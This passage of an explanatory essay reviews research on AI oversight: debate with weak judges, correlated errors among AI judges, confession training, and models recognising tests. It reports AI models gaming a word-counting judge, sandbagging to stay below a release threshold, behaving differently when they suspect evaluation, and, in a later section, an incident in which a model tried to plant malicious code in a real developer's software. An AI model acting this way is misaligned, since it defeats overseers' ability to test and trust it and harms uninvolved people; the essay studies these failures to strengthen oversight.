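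The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two theoretical advances. A 2023 version, *doubly-efficient debate*, needs only a reasonable amount of computing from the honest side, even against an opponent with exponentially more. A 2025 version deals with *obfuscated arguments*, which are so long and tangled that the honest side may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. In the example, the honest debater would know that the total is wrong but not which half contains the error.

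### What happened when judges heard debates

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which might be true or false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

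The gain is real but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below 50% and would have gained almost nine of the 16 points by answering with a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

AI judges mostly did not improve. In one set-up, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3% to about 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall may be due to chance. Combining the weighted votes of several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when the judges were people. No panel method significantly helped the AI judges.

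The experiment by Elasky and colleagues may explain some of the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, argued for or against it. Neither had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic's argument to the proposer's raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

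In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections and treat them as testimony, which only shifts trust from one model to another. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues point out, and every problem in their experiment had an answer that a program could check.

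They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. Rebuttals may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that with a deliberately weakened judge, a critique helped, and letting the first model reply to it helped more. The judge's verdicts still became less reliable during training, but they declined less when the model could reply.

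### Models that are wrong together

A second model adds little as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

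Mistakes in the answer key seem unlikely to explain most of this agreement, though they may explain part of it, because two good models will agree when the official answer is wrong. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, and mistakes in the key could not cause that pattern. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

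Shared errors distort the marks that one model gives another. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct, so Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with nine judges and developed a measure of how alike two models are. In its simplest form, the measure is

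(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree by chance on 82%. If they are actually right or wrong together on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for which wrong answers each model tends to give and how strongly it favors them.

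Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, but a weaker correlation, between 0.35 and 0.65, remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

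Adding more AI judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. This resembles the earlier common-cause example, where extra layers could not bring the failure rate below 5%.

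A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while the majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key would not have known which one to believe. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

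The obvious remedy is to pick a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models with public weights and found that it helps surprisingly little. They calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

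p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Then 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which would reduce that share only to 8.2% in this example. Halving each model's error rate would reduce it to 4.2%, even at the higher correlation. In the study's measurements, mixing families had a small and inconsistent effect. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

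A verifier that doesn't know the right answers can still catch some errors that two models share. It asks both models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both have made a mistake, and how often this happens gives a minimum rate of shared error. The test misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and models that rarely contradict themselves will make most of their errors this way.

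These experiments concern honest mistakes on questions with known answers. They don't show how often one model would knowingly cover for another.

### A model as a witness against itself

A model may also have useful information about its own conduct. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to report their own failures. After answering a request, the model writes a *confession* that lists what a good answer had to do, whether its answer did it, and any doubts or conflicts. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the answer and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

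Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line. They argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the second reward. If a false denial fools the judge half of the time, confessing earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time. That is likely if the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

One experiment used an AI judge that was bad at counting. A model had to write sentences with a prescribed number of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures as training continued. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, in which the model reported its own failures, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Once a confession had pointed out a miscount, the judge could easily confirm it.

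The regress returns with this judge because it is also a model and does not have the correct answers. When the model being judged admits a failure, the judge has something specific to check. But if the model denies any failure, the judge has to search for a hidden one, which is the task that was too hard in the first place. If it finds nothing, it will reward a false denial as readily as a true one. The word-counting result is therefore encouraging mainly for failures that are obvious once someone points them out. Even with an explanation, the judge might fail to recognize a subtle flaw in a long program.

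Confessions also depend on what the model knows and what it is asked. Models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. That is reassuring about deliberate misconduct, but confessions, like interviews with a company's staff, won't reveal problems that the one answering hasn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer their questions honestly and still leave out something they didn't think to ask about.

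In a later comparison, training made models much more likely to connect their bad behaviour to a specific failure, except in a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model does badly on purpose. The models had read that a score above 50% would prevent their release. Many admitted giving wrong answers, but not that they had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, though the motive may be the most important part of the confession for an overseer.

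### Models that recognise tests

Most of what people know about a model's conduct comes from tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the institute's findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected.

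A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a narrower figure from Anthropic. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure also comes from an AI judge's assessment, so it depends on another checker of the same general kind.

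The effect on test evidence could be large. Suppose 10% of models would misbehave in real use, and a test catches 80% of those that don't recognise it. Safe models always pass. The table shows the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed:

| Share of runs in which an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well | Chance that a model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 48% | 6.1% |
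| 96% | 9.7% |

In the last row, which is the worst case, the verifier learns almost nothing when the model passes the test. The 96% from AISI's test does not establish that this case holds, because nobody has shown that the model would have behaved badly in those runs if it had not suspected a test.

It also matters how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work. If a model wonders whether it is being tested in 96% of tests and 96% of real tasks, it may behave the same way in both, and the test would still be informative. Constant suspicion could even deter misconduct, as random inspections do. The problem arises when a model can tell tests from real tasks. Rahman's contract for the lazy monitor failed in this way once the monitor learned which days were tests.

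Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in the software of a real developer unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

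Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have been more aware that they were in a test. Separating the two explanations would require a scenario that the newer models don't recognise as a test, and a reliable way to confirm that they don't.
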